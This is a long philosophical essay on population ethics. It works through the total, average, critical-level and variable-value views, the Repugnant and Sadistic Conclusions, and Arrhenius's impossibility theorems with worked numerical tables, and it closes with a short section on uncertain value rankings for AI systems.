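Sakamoto shows that the conflict doesn't depend on a long list of different harms. He combines two modest-sounding principles. One is that a large gain to a badly off person outweighs a tiny loss to each of any number of well-off people. The other is that a small loss to one person is acceptable if it brings large enough gains to some fixed number of others. Suppose a gain of 10 to a poor person outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of rich people, and a gain of 5 to each of three people outweighs a loss of 1 to any one person. We start with 6 poor people at 10 and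 198 rich people at 100.

| Stage | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After each poor person in turn gains 10, at a cost of 1 to every rich person | 20 | 94 |
| After each poor person loses 1 eleven times, each time giving 5 to three different rich people | 9 | 99 |

The two principles imply that no step makes things worse, so by transitivity the last outcome is at least as good as the first, even though everyone is worse off in the last one.

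A natural response is to deny that gains to the rich can justify taking 11 units from a poor person, one unit at a time. Sakamoto instead changes the second principle so that the gains must go to a certain proportion of the population rather than a fixed number of people. This version is consistent with protecting the badly off, but it makes the ranking depend on people the choice doesn't affect. If the proportion is half, gains to 100 people can justify a small loss in a village of 200, but in Large, 500 billion people would have to gain to justify the same loss.

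## Totals, averages and other rules for populations of different size

Harsanyi's theorem covers a fixed list of people, so it makes no difference whether we add up their welfare or average it. If every outcome contains only Ann and Bob, the average is always half the total, so the outcome with the higher total also has the higher average. Small and Large contain different numbers of people, so the one with the higher total can have the lower average.

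Let n be the number of beings in an outcome and a their average welfare, so that their total welfare is na. Four rules then give these scores:

| Rule | Value of an outcome | Small | Large | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | na | 800 billion | 2,000 billion | Large |
| Average view | a | 80 | 2 | Small |
| Critical level of 5 | n(a − 5) | 750 billion | −3,000 billion | Small |
| Variable value | a × g(n) | 727 billion | 182 billion | Small |

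On a critical-level view, a new life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above some level, here 5. We subtract 5 from each life's welfare before adding, so each life in Large counts as −3.

On a variable-value view, we multiply the average by a function of population size, g(n), that rises at first and then levels off. The table uses g(n) = 100n/(n + 100), with n in billions. When n is small, g(n) is close to n and the rule works like the total view. But g(n) never reaches 100 billion, so among very large populations only the average makes much difference. Hurka (1983) proposed principles of this kind in *Value and population size* because many of us think extra people have more value when the population is small.

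### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, 400 billion lives at 2 are exactly as good as Small, and one more such life makes the larger population better. Improving the lives in Small only raises the number of lives at 2 needed to outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2008) quotes Parfit's original statement of this result, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. According to the entry, Sidgwick had come close to noticing this when he saw that utilitarians should want a population to keep growing past the size at which average happiness is highest.

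Lives can be barely worth living for different reasons. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) describes one world where people live about as long as a flower blooms, and another where they have all the best things in life but almost as much that is terrible. In a third, which he calls Drab Z, nothing is bad and very little is good, and the pleasures might be "muzak and potatoes". He finds the Repugnant Conclusion much less repugnant in the first case, because some of the best things in life would still exist. On the total view, the three worlds are equally good if they contain the same total welfare.

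Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who argue that our first reaction to it comes from one or more biases. For example, we may be unable to imagine a trillion lives, and so fail to see how much value they contain. Parfit replies that we don't need to imagine the number to understand the belief that no number would be enough. That is true, but it doesn't show the belief is reliable. Someone whose feelings hardly changed between a million lives and a trillion would probably form the same belief whether or not it was correct.

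Tännsjö also argues that privileged people today have lives much like those in the huge population. If our own lives are barely worth living, we can hardly find such lives repugnant. *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* grants that a world of such lives is not repugnant in itself. Most people object to ranking it above a world of excellent lives, and Tännsjö's claim doesn't remove that objection. If our lives are at 2, lives at 80 are far better than any we know, which could make Small more attractive.

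The best reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion is probably what we would have to give up to avoid it. Greaves points out that accepting it avoids the contradiction in every impossibility theorem about population, since each theorem assumes that we must avoid this conclusion or something close to it.

### The case for averaging

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because no number of lives at 2 has an average of 80. Few philosophers endorse it, but Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, name Harsanyi as one who did. The average view fits well with his impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone who exists. She can expect welfare of 80 in Small and 2 in Large, so she chooses Small.

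This argument assumes that the observer is certain to exist. Suppose instead that she is one of 1,000 billion possible people. All of them would exist in Large, but only 10 billion would exist in Small, so she has a 1% chance of existing in Small, with a welfare of 80. If we count non-existence as 0, her expected welfare is 0.8 in Small and 2 in Large, so she chooses Large. The thought experiment therefore favours averaging only if we have already decided to leave out people who never exist.

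A second argument for averaging is that it doesn't require a zero point, the level at which a life becomes worth living. Two people at 5 have a higher total than three people at 3 (10 against 9), but adding 3 to every figure reverses the order (16 against 18). The pair has the higher average in both cases.

But a rule that ignores the zero point also has a serious fault, because it can't distinguish adding a good life from adding a terrible one. Suppose ten people are in torment, all with welfare of −100. If we add ten more people at −90, the average rises to −95, so on the average view the world has improved. The average can rise even if the people who already exist become worse off. If one person is at −100, and we lower her to −101 and add nine people at −99, the average rises to −99.2, even though nobody has gained anything and ten people are now in torment instead of one.

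The rule also goes wrong when most lives are good. Take ten people at 50:

| Change | New average |
|---|---|
| Add one person at −10 | 44.5 |
| Add ten people at 20 | 35 |

On the average view, the first change is better, even though it adds a life worse than nothing and the second adds only lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. An averagist can reply that she doesn't want anyone to suffer and would rather make neither change. Parfit offers the same defence for people who hold a critical-level view, and calls the name unfair because they would regret the existence of people who suffer. But he can't see how their view could be true.

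*A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (Pressman 2015) starts from the observation that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. This is a fair defence against the Sadistic Conclusion, which many other rules also imply. It helps less when everyone is in torment, because adding people at −90 always makes things worse on the total view and on any view with a positive critical level.

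### The long dead

On the average view, the value of a birth depends on how everyone else's life goes, including the lives of people who died long ago. If a child will have welfare of 40 and no one else's welfare changes, her birth makes the world better if the average is 30 and worse if it is 50. Prospective parents might then have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection.

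In *Sum of Averages*, Grill tries to prevent the welfare of the ancient Egyptians from affecting whether a birth today is good. The proposed rule averages each person's lifetime welfare only with that of people born at about the same time, then adds up the averages. Grill accepts that this rule still implies the Sadistic Conclusion and faces a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that Hurka described in 1982. Because the rule adds up generations, 100 generations with an average welfare of 80 score 8,000, which is less than the 8,002 scored by 4,001 generations with an average welfare of 2.

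*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* replies that the rule is open to objections very similar to the original one. The value of a birth still depends on everyone born at the same time, however far away they live. Under the rule, it also matters when people are born, even if their welfare stays the same. Suppose one generation consists of people at 90 and 60, and the next of people at 40 and 20. The averages are 75 and 30, which add up to 105. If the person at 60 had been born a generation later, the averages would be 90 and 40, which add up to 130.

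An averagist could instead ignore the past and average only over lives still to come. Tarsney and Thomas show how this could put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose an early planner can create either a person at welfare level 0, who will die before a later planner chooses, or a person at −1, who will live after that choice. The later planner can create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

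| Early choice | Later choice | Average for the early planner | Average for the later planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Person at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Person at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Person at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

After a person at 0, the later planner chooses one person at 6. After a person at −1, she chooses three people at 5. The early planner foresees this and creates the person at −1, because the resulting average is 3.5 rather than 3. Both planners follow the rule correctly, but both would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three at 5.

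### Lives, years or moments

An averagist also has to decide what to average over. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, notes that utilitarians combine happiness across people and across times. Classical utilitarians add it up in both cases, but someone could instead average across people, across times, or both. According to Tarsney and Thomas, Hurka's distinctions lead to at least twelve versions of the average view.

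The choice can change the ranking. Take two worlds with ten people each:

| | Long lives | Short lives |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has | 80 years at 1 a year | 20 years at 2 a year |
| Average per life | 80 | 40 |
| Average per year lived | 1 | 2 |

If we average over lives, the first world is better, but if we average over years, the second is. Averaging over years has an unattractive consequence when someone's later years are good but less good than her earlier ones. If a woman has 60 years at 2 and then 20 years at 1, the last 20 years lower her average from 2 to 1.75, so the rule implies that it would be better if she died at 60.

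Critics sometimes object that averagists should want to kill unhappy people. This is a good objection to averaging the welfare of whoever is alive at a given moment, because killing an unhappy person can raise that average. It doesn't apply to averaging over whole lives, because the dead still count. If someone kills a man who has reached a lifetime welfare of 20 and would have reached 30, his life counts as 20 instead of 30, so the average is lower.

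We could also take the average for each generation and then average those figures. Suppose one history has 1 billion people at 10 followed by 9 billion at 20, and another has 5 billion at 17 in each of two generations. The first history has the higher average per life, 19 against 17, but the second has the higher average per generation, 17 against 15, because the small, worse-off generation in the first history counts as much as the large one.

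Tarsney and Thomas think lives are the most plausible unit. This seems right if we care about people rather than generations or stretches of time. But it means a baby who lives for one day with welfare near 0 lowers the average as much as an 80-year life at 0 would. We could weight lives by their length, which Tarsney and Thomas say is natural for anyone who thinks stages of a life matter more fundamentally than whole lives, but that weighting brings back the problem with the woman's last 20 years.

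### Averaging against a large background

Most of the beings in the history of the world will exist whatever we choose. Tarsney and Thomas call these beings the background population. They prove that if this population is large enough, the average view ranks our options the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

We can see why by working out how far a new group changes the average. Suppose there are N background lives with average welfare c, and we add n lives with average welfare a. The average for everyone is then

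c + n(a − c)/(N + n)

The top of the fraction, n(a − c), is the new group's value on a critical-level view with critical level c. The bottom depends on how many people we add, but if N is enormous, it is almost the same for every option. The option with the largest critical-level value therefore gives the highest average.

For example, compare ten lives at 12 with one life at 20. If nobody else exists, averaging ranks the single life higher, at 20 against 12. If there are also 1,000 lives at 10, averaging ranks the ten lives higher, because adding them gives an average of about 10.02, while adding the single life gives about 10.01. A critical level of 10 also ranks the ten lives higher, with a score of 20 against 10 for the single life.

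The background population in this example could be much smaller. With eight lives at 10, the two options have the same average, and with nine, the ten lives are the better option.

The table at the start of this section left out everyone in the past. If we include background lives with average welfare of 0, the average view eventually ranks Large above Small:

| Background lives at 0 | Average with Small | Average with Large | Better |
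|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2 | Small |
| 100 billion | 7.27 | 1.82 | Small |
| 650 billion | 1.21 | 1.21 | Equally good |
| 10,000 billion | 0.08 | 0.18 | Large |

Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, which is too few to reverse the ranking. But animals also have welfare. Tarsney and Thomas assume, very cautiously, that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any one time and that a tenth of them die each year. That means about 660 million billion mammals have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 500 billion billion.

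The background population is still far more than the 650 billion we need even if a mouse counts for less than a person when we take an average. If every past mammal counts as a fiftieth of a person, a weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, the background is about 10 million billion. If we weight animals by both the number of neurons in the cortex and the length of their lives, it falls to about 10,000 billion.

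Most wild animals die young, so their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero, and Tarsney and Thomas think it may well be slightly negative. If it is negative, adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing could, strangely, raise the average.

Aliens might outnumber all the animals that have lived on Earth. The universe seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if there are many civilisations, nearly all of them are probably beyond our influence. Nobody knows how well their members live. If their average welfare is 50, the average view ranks Small far above Large. If it is 90, even Small lowers the overall average, and the average view implies that it would be better for there to be no future people at all.

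This is a much larger version of the Egyptology problem. It also weakens the main reason for adopting the average view, which was to avoid ranking Large above Small. Tarsney and Thomas note that averaging can imply conclusions similar to the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, though they don't offer their result primarily as an objection. If the background population's average welfare is 0, adding a vast number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. If it is 50, adding enough lives at 20 can be worse than adding a group of people in torment.

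The background also affects how much humanity's survival matters on the average view. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, 10 billion people are alive with welfare of 1 and face a 50% chance of catastrophe. If they avoid it, 100 million billion people will live after them with welfare of 2. With no background, today's people should be willing to give up an average of 0.00000002 units of welfare to reduce the risk by one in 100 million. With 10,000 billion background lives at 0, they should be willing to give up about 0.00004 units. With 100 billion billion, the figure is about 0.2 units, or a fifth of their welfare, which is almost the same as on the total view.

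### Where critical levels break

If large enough background populations make averaging work like a critical-level view, we might prefer to choose the critical level ourselves. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended views of this kind. The value of a birth then depends only on the new person's welfare, and not on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

With a critical level of 5, no number of lives at 2 can be better than Small, because each one makes the outcome worse. But lives at 6 each add 1, so just over 750 billion of them are better than Small. Greaves calls this kind of result the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. How bad it is depends on what a life at the critical level is like. Parfit thinks it would be much less repugnant if such lives were "reasonably good", as Broome supposes.

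But raising the critical level makes another problem worse. With a level of 5, Large scores −3,000 billion. A world of 10 billion people in torment at −80 scores only −850 billion, so Large ranks as worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living. If we raised the level to 30 to make the Weak Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, even adding a life at 29 would make the world worse.

Parfit considers replacing the single level with a range, running from a life barely worth living up to one that is reasonably good. On one version, lives within the range neither add nor subtract value. This avoids implying that good lives make the world worse. However, if the range runs from 0 to 5, a world of 1,000 billion people at 4 is no better than a world with the same number of people at 1. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion.

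On another version, one outcome is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the range. This avoids the Callous Conclusion, since lives at 4 score higher than the same number of lives at 1 whatever the critical level is. But it leaves many outcomes unranked. For example, Large scores higher than Small at critical levels below about 1.2 and lower at levels above that, so neither is better if the range is from 0 to 5.

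Someone unsure about Small and Large may welcome that answer, but it is much harder to accept when we compare Large with the 10 billion people in torment. Large is better at a critical level of 0, where the totals are 2,000 billion and −800 billion, but worse at a critical level of 5. So this version also implies that a world where everyone has a life worth living is no better than one where everyone is in torment.

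### Where diminishing value breaks

A variable-value rule can give the first good lives great weight without letting huge numbers of poor lives outweigh excellent ones. With the function in the table, the total for lives at 2 stays below 200 billion however many there are, so they can never be better than Small at 727 billion.

This rule ranks outcomes as the average view would if each outcome also contained 100 billion imaginary people at 0. Since g(n) = 100n/(n + 100), the value of an outcome is 100 times its total welfare divided by n + 100. Small's score of 727 billion is therefore 100 billion times 7.27, its average when the imaginary people are included.

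The rule therefore has some of the faults of averaging. If we add 1 billion people at −10 to Small, its score falls to 712 billion. If we add 100 billion people at 2 instead, it falls to 476 billion, so the rule ranks adding the lives that are worse than nothing as the better option. When 1,000 billion people are living at −100, adding someone at −90 counts as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas also prove that, when the real background population is large enough, variable-value views behave like critical-level views with the level at the background's average, as averaging does.

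Parfit's main objection concerns suffering. On our rule, 1,000 billion people at −80 score −7,273 billion. Adding another 1,000 billion people like them would lower the score only to −7,619 billion, so the second group's suffering would count for less than 5% as much as the first group's. Parfit thinks additional suffering never becomes less bad in this way, and that seems clearly right.

Parfit also finds it implausible that the value of extra lives diminishes only when those lives are good. Good lives would then have a limited total value, while the badness of bad lives could add up without limit. If one person in a million had a terrible life and everyone else had a wonderful one, the world would eventually become worse as it grew, and a large enough world would be worse than one with nobody in it.

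It is also difficult to decide how quickly the value should diminish. Suppose 10,000 billion people live at 100, and one more person is born who lives at 80, as people do in Small. Our rule implies that her excellent life makes the outcome worse, which is hard to believe. To avoid this, we have to replace the 100 billion in the formula with at least 2,500 billion. But with 2,500 billion, Small scores 797 billion and Large scores 1,429 billion, so Large is better after all.

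The revised rule still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, because no population at 2 can score more than 5,000 billion, and a large enough population at 80 can. But anyone who adopted the rule because they thought Small was better than Large no longer has that reason to accept it.

Some rules with diminishing value never count an extra good life as making things worse. Theodore Sider described one in 1991, called geometrism. We list people with positive welfare from the best off to the worst off, count the first person's welfare in full, and divide each later person's welfare by a larger and larger number. If we halve the weight each time, lives at 2 contribute 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which never adds up to more than 4. (People with negative welfare go in a separate list, starting with the worst off.)

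Geometrism has the problem of giving the most weight to the best-off people. In Greaves's example, Jim has a welfare level of 100 and Bob has 20. With the halved weights, their score is 100 + 10 = 110. If both were at 65, they would have more total welfare and perfect equality, but their score would be only 65 + 32.5 = 97.5. Sider used geometrism to show that a variable-value rule need not count extra good lives as making an outcome worse. He didn't propose it as the correct rule.

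## Why no rule satisfies every plausible condition

Every rule for comparing populations of different size ranks some outcomes in a way that most people find hard to accept. We might hope that someone will eventually find a better rule. But Arrhenius has proved that no rule can meet certain conditions that each look reasonable. One of his simpler theorems uses four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

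1. Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
2. Inequality Aversion: for any number of well-off people, any lower level of welfare and any level in between, there is some number of people at the lower level such that moving both groups to the level in between would be at least as good.
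3. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has equal welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
4. Dominance Addition: if everyone who already exists becomes better off, and we add people whose lives are worth living, the outcome does not become worse.

Quality rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, shows in three lines that the other conditions lead to it. Suppose 1,000 people at 100 are a population of the kind that Quality requires. We can change it in three steps:

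| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | | |
| 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | Not worse | Dominance Addition |
| 100,000 people at 2 | At least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 100,000 people at 3 | Better | Egalitarian Dominance |

Quality implies that the population of 1,000 people at 100 is at least as good as the population of 100,000 people at 3. The population of 1,000 must then be better than 100,000 people at 2, and therefore better than the mixed population of people at 101 and 1. But Dominance Addition implies that the mixed population isn't worse than the 1,000 people at 100, so no transitive ranking can meet all four conditions.

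The argument doesn't depend on the number 99,000, which we chose so that moving everyone to 2 leaves the total at 200,000. If someone demanded that total gains to the badly off be a hundred times as large as total losses to the well off, we could add 9.9 million people at 1 instead, because the 1,000 people lose 99,000 units between them. The argument would then work as before. Arrhenius (2021), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, points out that Inequality Aversion rules out roughly only those theories that give the best off some kind of absolute priority.

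Earlier impossibility theorems used conditions about average welfare, which require a cardinal scale. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius proved a version that assumes much less about measurement. Its conditions don't require a cardinal scale because they refer only to higher and lower levels of welfare.

We can see which condition each of the familiar rules breaks by scoring the four populations:

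| Rule | 1,000 at 100 | 1,000 at 101, 99,000 at 1 | 100,000 at 2 | 100,000 at 3 | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | Quality |
| Average view | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 5 | 95,000 | −300,000 | −300,000 | −200,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Geometrism, halving weights | 200 | 202 | 4 | 6 | Inequality Aversion |

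Averagists can defend their answer by saying that the extra people make the population very unequal. Arrhenius accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but the inequality has to outweigh a benefit to everyone who was there before. In Parfit's older mere addition paradox, the original people gain nothing when others join them, so Dominance Addition is harder to reject. The benefit could also be much larger. If the original 1,000 people rose to a welfare level of 10,000 instead of 101, we could add 9,998,000 people at level 1 and then move everyone to level 2 without changing the total.

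### Weaker conditions

Someone may still reject Dominance Addition or Inequality Aversion, so Arrhenius looked for weaker conditions that lead to similar trouble. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, keeps Egalitarian Dominance and combines it with four others:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if it brings some large enough number of the worst off up to that person's new level |
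| General Non-Extreme Priority | A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it raises some large enough number of others from lives barely worth living to excellent ones |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some excellent population is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living |

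Non-Elitism replaces Inequality Aversion, which can involve large losses to a few people for small gains to many. Suppose one person is at 4 and three are at 1, and one person's gain is enough to justify a slight loss to another. The first trade lowers the best-off person to 3 and raises one of the others to 3. Two more trades each lower one person from 3 to 2 and raise another from 1 to 2. Everyone ends up at 2, and nobody loses more than 1 unit in a single trade.

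Each round doubles the number of people we need, so bringing one person down from 101 to 2 takes 99 rounds and about 630 billion billion billion people. That number is enormous but finite, and Quality applies to populations of any size. The method assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Thomas suggests thinking of a small step as the welfare someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate.

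Weak Quality Addition is a condition for avoiding what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a kind of result worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, the total view ranks 1,000 people at welfare −100 plus 200,001 people at welfare 1 above 1,000 people at welfare 100, because the totals are 100,001 and 100,000.

Thomas found a mistake in the proof of this stronger theorem. Arrhenius tried to show that rules meeting the other conditions lead to a very repugnant result, and that the group of bystanders can stay the same however many terrible lives we add and however bad they are. Thomas could prove this only if the bystanders may differ from case to case. The corrected theorem is slightly weaker, but Thomas doesn't think its conclusion is much less repugnant.

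Not everyone accepts the conditions. Simon Knutsson denies that every theory of population ethics is unsatisfactory, and thinks people disagree about this mainly because they start from different judgements, such as whether a good theory must allow one person's happiness to make up for another's suffering. Someone who rejects all such trade-offs will reject General Non-Extreme Priority, since the person who loses may already be in agony. But they must then refuse to make one person in agony very slightly worse off, even to give a billion others excellent lives.

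### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Giving up Quality lets us keep the other three conditions of the simpler theorem. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Broome, Greaves and Tännsjö, published a joint statement about the Repugnant Conclusion. Sakamoto (2024) reports in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that they argued avoiding it should not be the exclusive and main objective in the search for an acceptable theory. People can agree with this without believing the conclusion is true, as long as they accept that implying it isn't enough to rule a theory out.

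Spears and Budolfson gave another reason not to treat it as decisive. A rule may avoid the conclusion when we compare whole populations but imply something similar when we compare additions to an existing population. The average view does this when enough existing lives are at 0, because adding Large then gives a higher average than adding Small.

Sakamoto finds this much less counterintuitive than Parfit's original case. He also objects that Spears and Budolfson's theorem depends on conditions that many otherwise acceptable rules don't meet. For instance, a rule with a critical level of 5 avoids the result for lives at 2. The argument is still good against averagists, because it is hard to see why the presence of unaffected people at 0 should make the preference for poor lives acceptable.

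Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion may also commit us to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering more weight doesn't avoid this, as long as the weight is finite. If suffering counts ten times as much, the 1,000 people at −100 contribute −1,000,000, and just over 1.1 million people at 1 are enough to make the mixture better than 1,000 people at 100. Thomas's reconstruction also includes a proof that Dominance Addition, Egalitarian Dominance and general versions of Non-Elitism and Non-Extreme Priority imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so someone who gave up Quality to save these conditions has to accept it too.

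### Avoiding both conclusions

Economists and philosophers have often found that rules which avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic Conclusion instead. Sakamoto constructs a complete and transitive ranking that avoids both. It also meets several standard conditions, including impartiality, a Pareto condition and a form of continuity. In a simplified version, the value of a population is

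f(u₁ + … + uₙ) + (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The score is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare plus f, a function that rises with total welfare but never passes a fixed limit. The geometric mean counts as 0 if anyone has zero or negative welfare. For example, f(s) = 10s/(s + 1,000) for positive totals, which never reaches 10. The 1,000 people at 100 then score 109.9, while any number of people at 3 score less than 13. Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare, because it lowers the total and reduces the geometric mean to 0.

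Under this rule, one person with low welfare can drastically lower a population's score. A trillion people at 100 score about 110, but adding one person at 0 lowers the score to just under 10. It stays below 10 even if everyone else's welfare rises to a million. One person living alone at 12 scores 12.1, so the rule ranks that life above a population with a trillion people at a million and one at 0. Sakamoto himself thinks this is unacceptable. The rule also breaks Dominance Addition, since our mixed population of people at 101 and 1 scores only 11.

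The impossibility returns when Sakamoto imposes two stronger requirements. The first is that a rule must avoid the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough number of lives at some fixed level, such as just above a critical level, is better than any given population, however well off. The second is that if one group is better than another on its own, adding the better group to a population must be at least as good as adding the other. The average view fails the second requirement, because adding the groups to a large population can reverse its ranking of them.

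Sakamoto proves that no rule can meet both requirements together with a weak preference for equality, the Pareto condition, continuity and the assumption that adding a life at some level makes at least one population neither better nor worse. Suppose that level is 5. The other conditions imply that adding a life at 5 then makes no difference to any population, so we can add 94,000 such lives to 1,000 people at 100. Equalising everyone's welfare gives 95,000 people at 6, which is at least as good, so 95,000 people at 7 are better than the original 1,000 at 100.

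Without the assumption that adding some kind of life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, a rule could rank smaller populations as always better, even one person in agony over two people in bliss. Sakamoto concludes that the serious candidate rules either accept the Weak Repugnant Conclusion or let the value of adding a life depend on who else exists.

### Absolute priority

If the best things in life have absolute priority over lesser goods, no number of lives without them can make up for their loss. Philosophers call this priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, suggests a total view of this kind, on which no population of lives barely worth living contains more welfare than any population of excellent lives. This view satisfies Quality but violates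 Inequality Aversion, because lowering the 1,000 people from 101 to 2 would destroy goods that nothing else can replace.

It is hard to say where the priority begins. If we can turn an excellent life into one barely worth living by small steps, then at some step a slight loss to one person must outweigh larger gains to any number of others, which violates Non-Elitism. Defenders of absolute priority can answer that no such series exists, because some losses, such as losing one's last friendship, are never small.

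Arrhenius has a good reply, which is that adding twenty years of horrible suffering to a life with sixty splendid years keeps all the best things but may leave the life as a whole barely worth living. A defender could give the worst suffering the same priority as the best goods. But we could add the suffering a minute at a time, so she would need to say which minute of pain, or which degree of intensity, makes the difference. Her ranking would also violate the continuity condition in Harsanyi's theorem, because no chance of losing a higher good, however small, would be worth taking to gain a lower one.

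The priority given to different goods also matters. *Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) gives needs priority over wants. A planner adds up how well people's needs are met and considers wants only to break ties. She may give some people less food to pay for other people's medicine, but never to pay for art classes. This is less extreme than always favouring the worst off, which would forbid taking 10 grams of rice from someone who lives on 400 grams a day, however much food millions of others would gain.

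The needs-first proposal fits many public decisions, but it doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if people in the larger population have some of their needs met. Suppose 1,000 people score 10 each for needs and have rich lives in every other way, while another 10,001 people score 1 each and have nothing else. The rule ranks the larger population higher, and the art and friendship in the smaller one don't affect the ranking. The proposal also includes the axiom that any population is at least as good as none, so it can't rank a world of people in torment below an empty one.

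### Leaving populations unranked

Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by denying that we can always compare populations precisely. Einstein and Mozart, for example, may be "imprecisely equally" great geniuses, meaning that neither is greater but they aren't exactly equal. Mozart and the physicist Niels Bohr may also be imprecisely equal, although Einstein was greater than Bohr. Because this relation isn't transitive, a series of populations, each imprecisely equal to the next, could lead from an excellent population to a worse one.

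Parfit applied this to a series in which the population grows and its level of welfare falls a little at each stage. In one step, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 and everyone else rises from 95 to 99. He suggested that the result is only imprecisely as good as what came before, because the gain in total welfare and equality must be weighed against a slight loss in the best things in life. He admitted that this isn't plausible in itself, but thought the Repugnant Conclusion was much harder to believe.

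Arrhenius doubts that there is any conflict in this step. The people who rise from 95 may gain more of the best things than the others lose. Or everyone may have the same best things before and after, with only their pains shared more equally. Even if one person's slight loss is hard to compare with another's gain, that difficulty should disappear once enough people gain.

He also points out that Parfit's appeal to the best things can't block the argument when the huge population has those things along with terrible suffering. If we accept the Repugnant Conclusion in that case, we must also accept it for an equally large population whose lives are drab but slightly better overall, because Egalitarian Dominance ranks the drab population higher. This is the version that Parfit found most repugnant.

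A range of critical levels from 0 to 5 also leaves the 1,000 people at 100 and the 100,000 people at 3 unranked, because the first population scores higher at a critical level of 5 and the second scores higher at 0. This view therefore violates Quality, though it never ranks the poor lives above the excellent ones.

Nebel agrees with Broome that it is arbitrary to leave such cases unranked. Broome compares them with the choice facing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide between fighting in the Second World War and caring for his mother. We can understand why neither choice was better, because patriotism and love are different values. But adding people seems only to give us more or less of the same value. Parfit, by appealing to the best things in life, at least identifies two values that could conflict.

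### Giving up transitivity

We could instead accept every step and deny that the conclusion follows. Larry Temkin has given the best-known arguments for taking this seriously. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), he describes two questions he has asked audiences. Is it better to suffer a pain for some time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long? And in a very long life, is it better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture? He estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter pain and the extra bite.

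These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. We can repeatedly make the torture slightly milder but much longer, until only an extra bite each month remains. People think each change makes things worse, but they also think the life with the extra bite is much better than the life with the torture. If the duration triples each time, 20 steps turn two years into about 7 billion years, so we may not trust our judgement about such lives. Temkin replies that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time.

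His explanation is that what matters in a comparison can depend on which alternatives are being compared. We multiply intensity by duration when two pains are nearly alike, but not when one is torture and the other is an itch. If the goodness of an outcome depended only on what it contains, we could give each outcome a score, and "better than" would have to be transitive because "has a higher score than" is.

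If A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, we can no longer trust much ordinary reasoning. Someone choosing among seven cars may test two, reject the worse one, and compare the winner with the next, but the car she buys may then depend on which two she tests first. A planner choosing among futures would have the same problem. Temkin once concluded that "better than" isn't transitive, but now thinks this claim was too strong. He treats transitivity as one of several attractive premises that can't all be true, which is also the most that Arrhenius's theorem can establish.

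### An uncertain ranking

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical resources. People disagree about which condition to give up, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into such a system. He proposes giving the system an uncertain ranking of outcomes instead of a definite one.

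One way to do this is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley shows that leaving a single pair in the circle unranked is never enough, because the remaining comparisons and transitivity would rank it. The range of critical levels from 0 to 5 leaves two pairs unranked, since it doesn't rank the 1,000 people at 100 against either the mixed population or the 100,000 people at 3.

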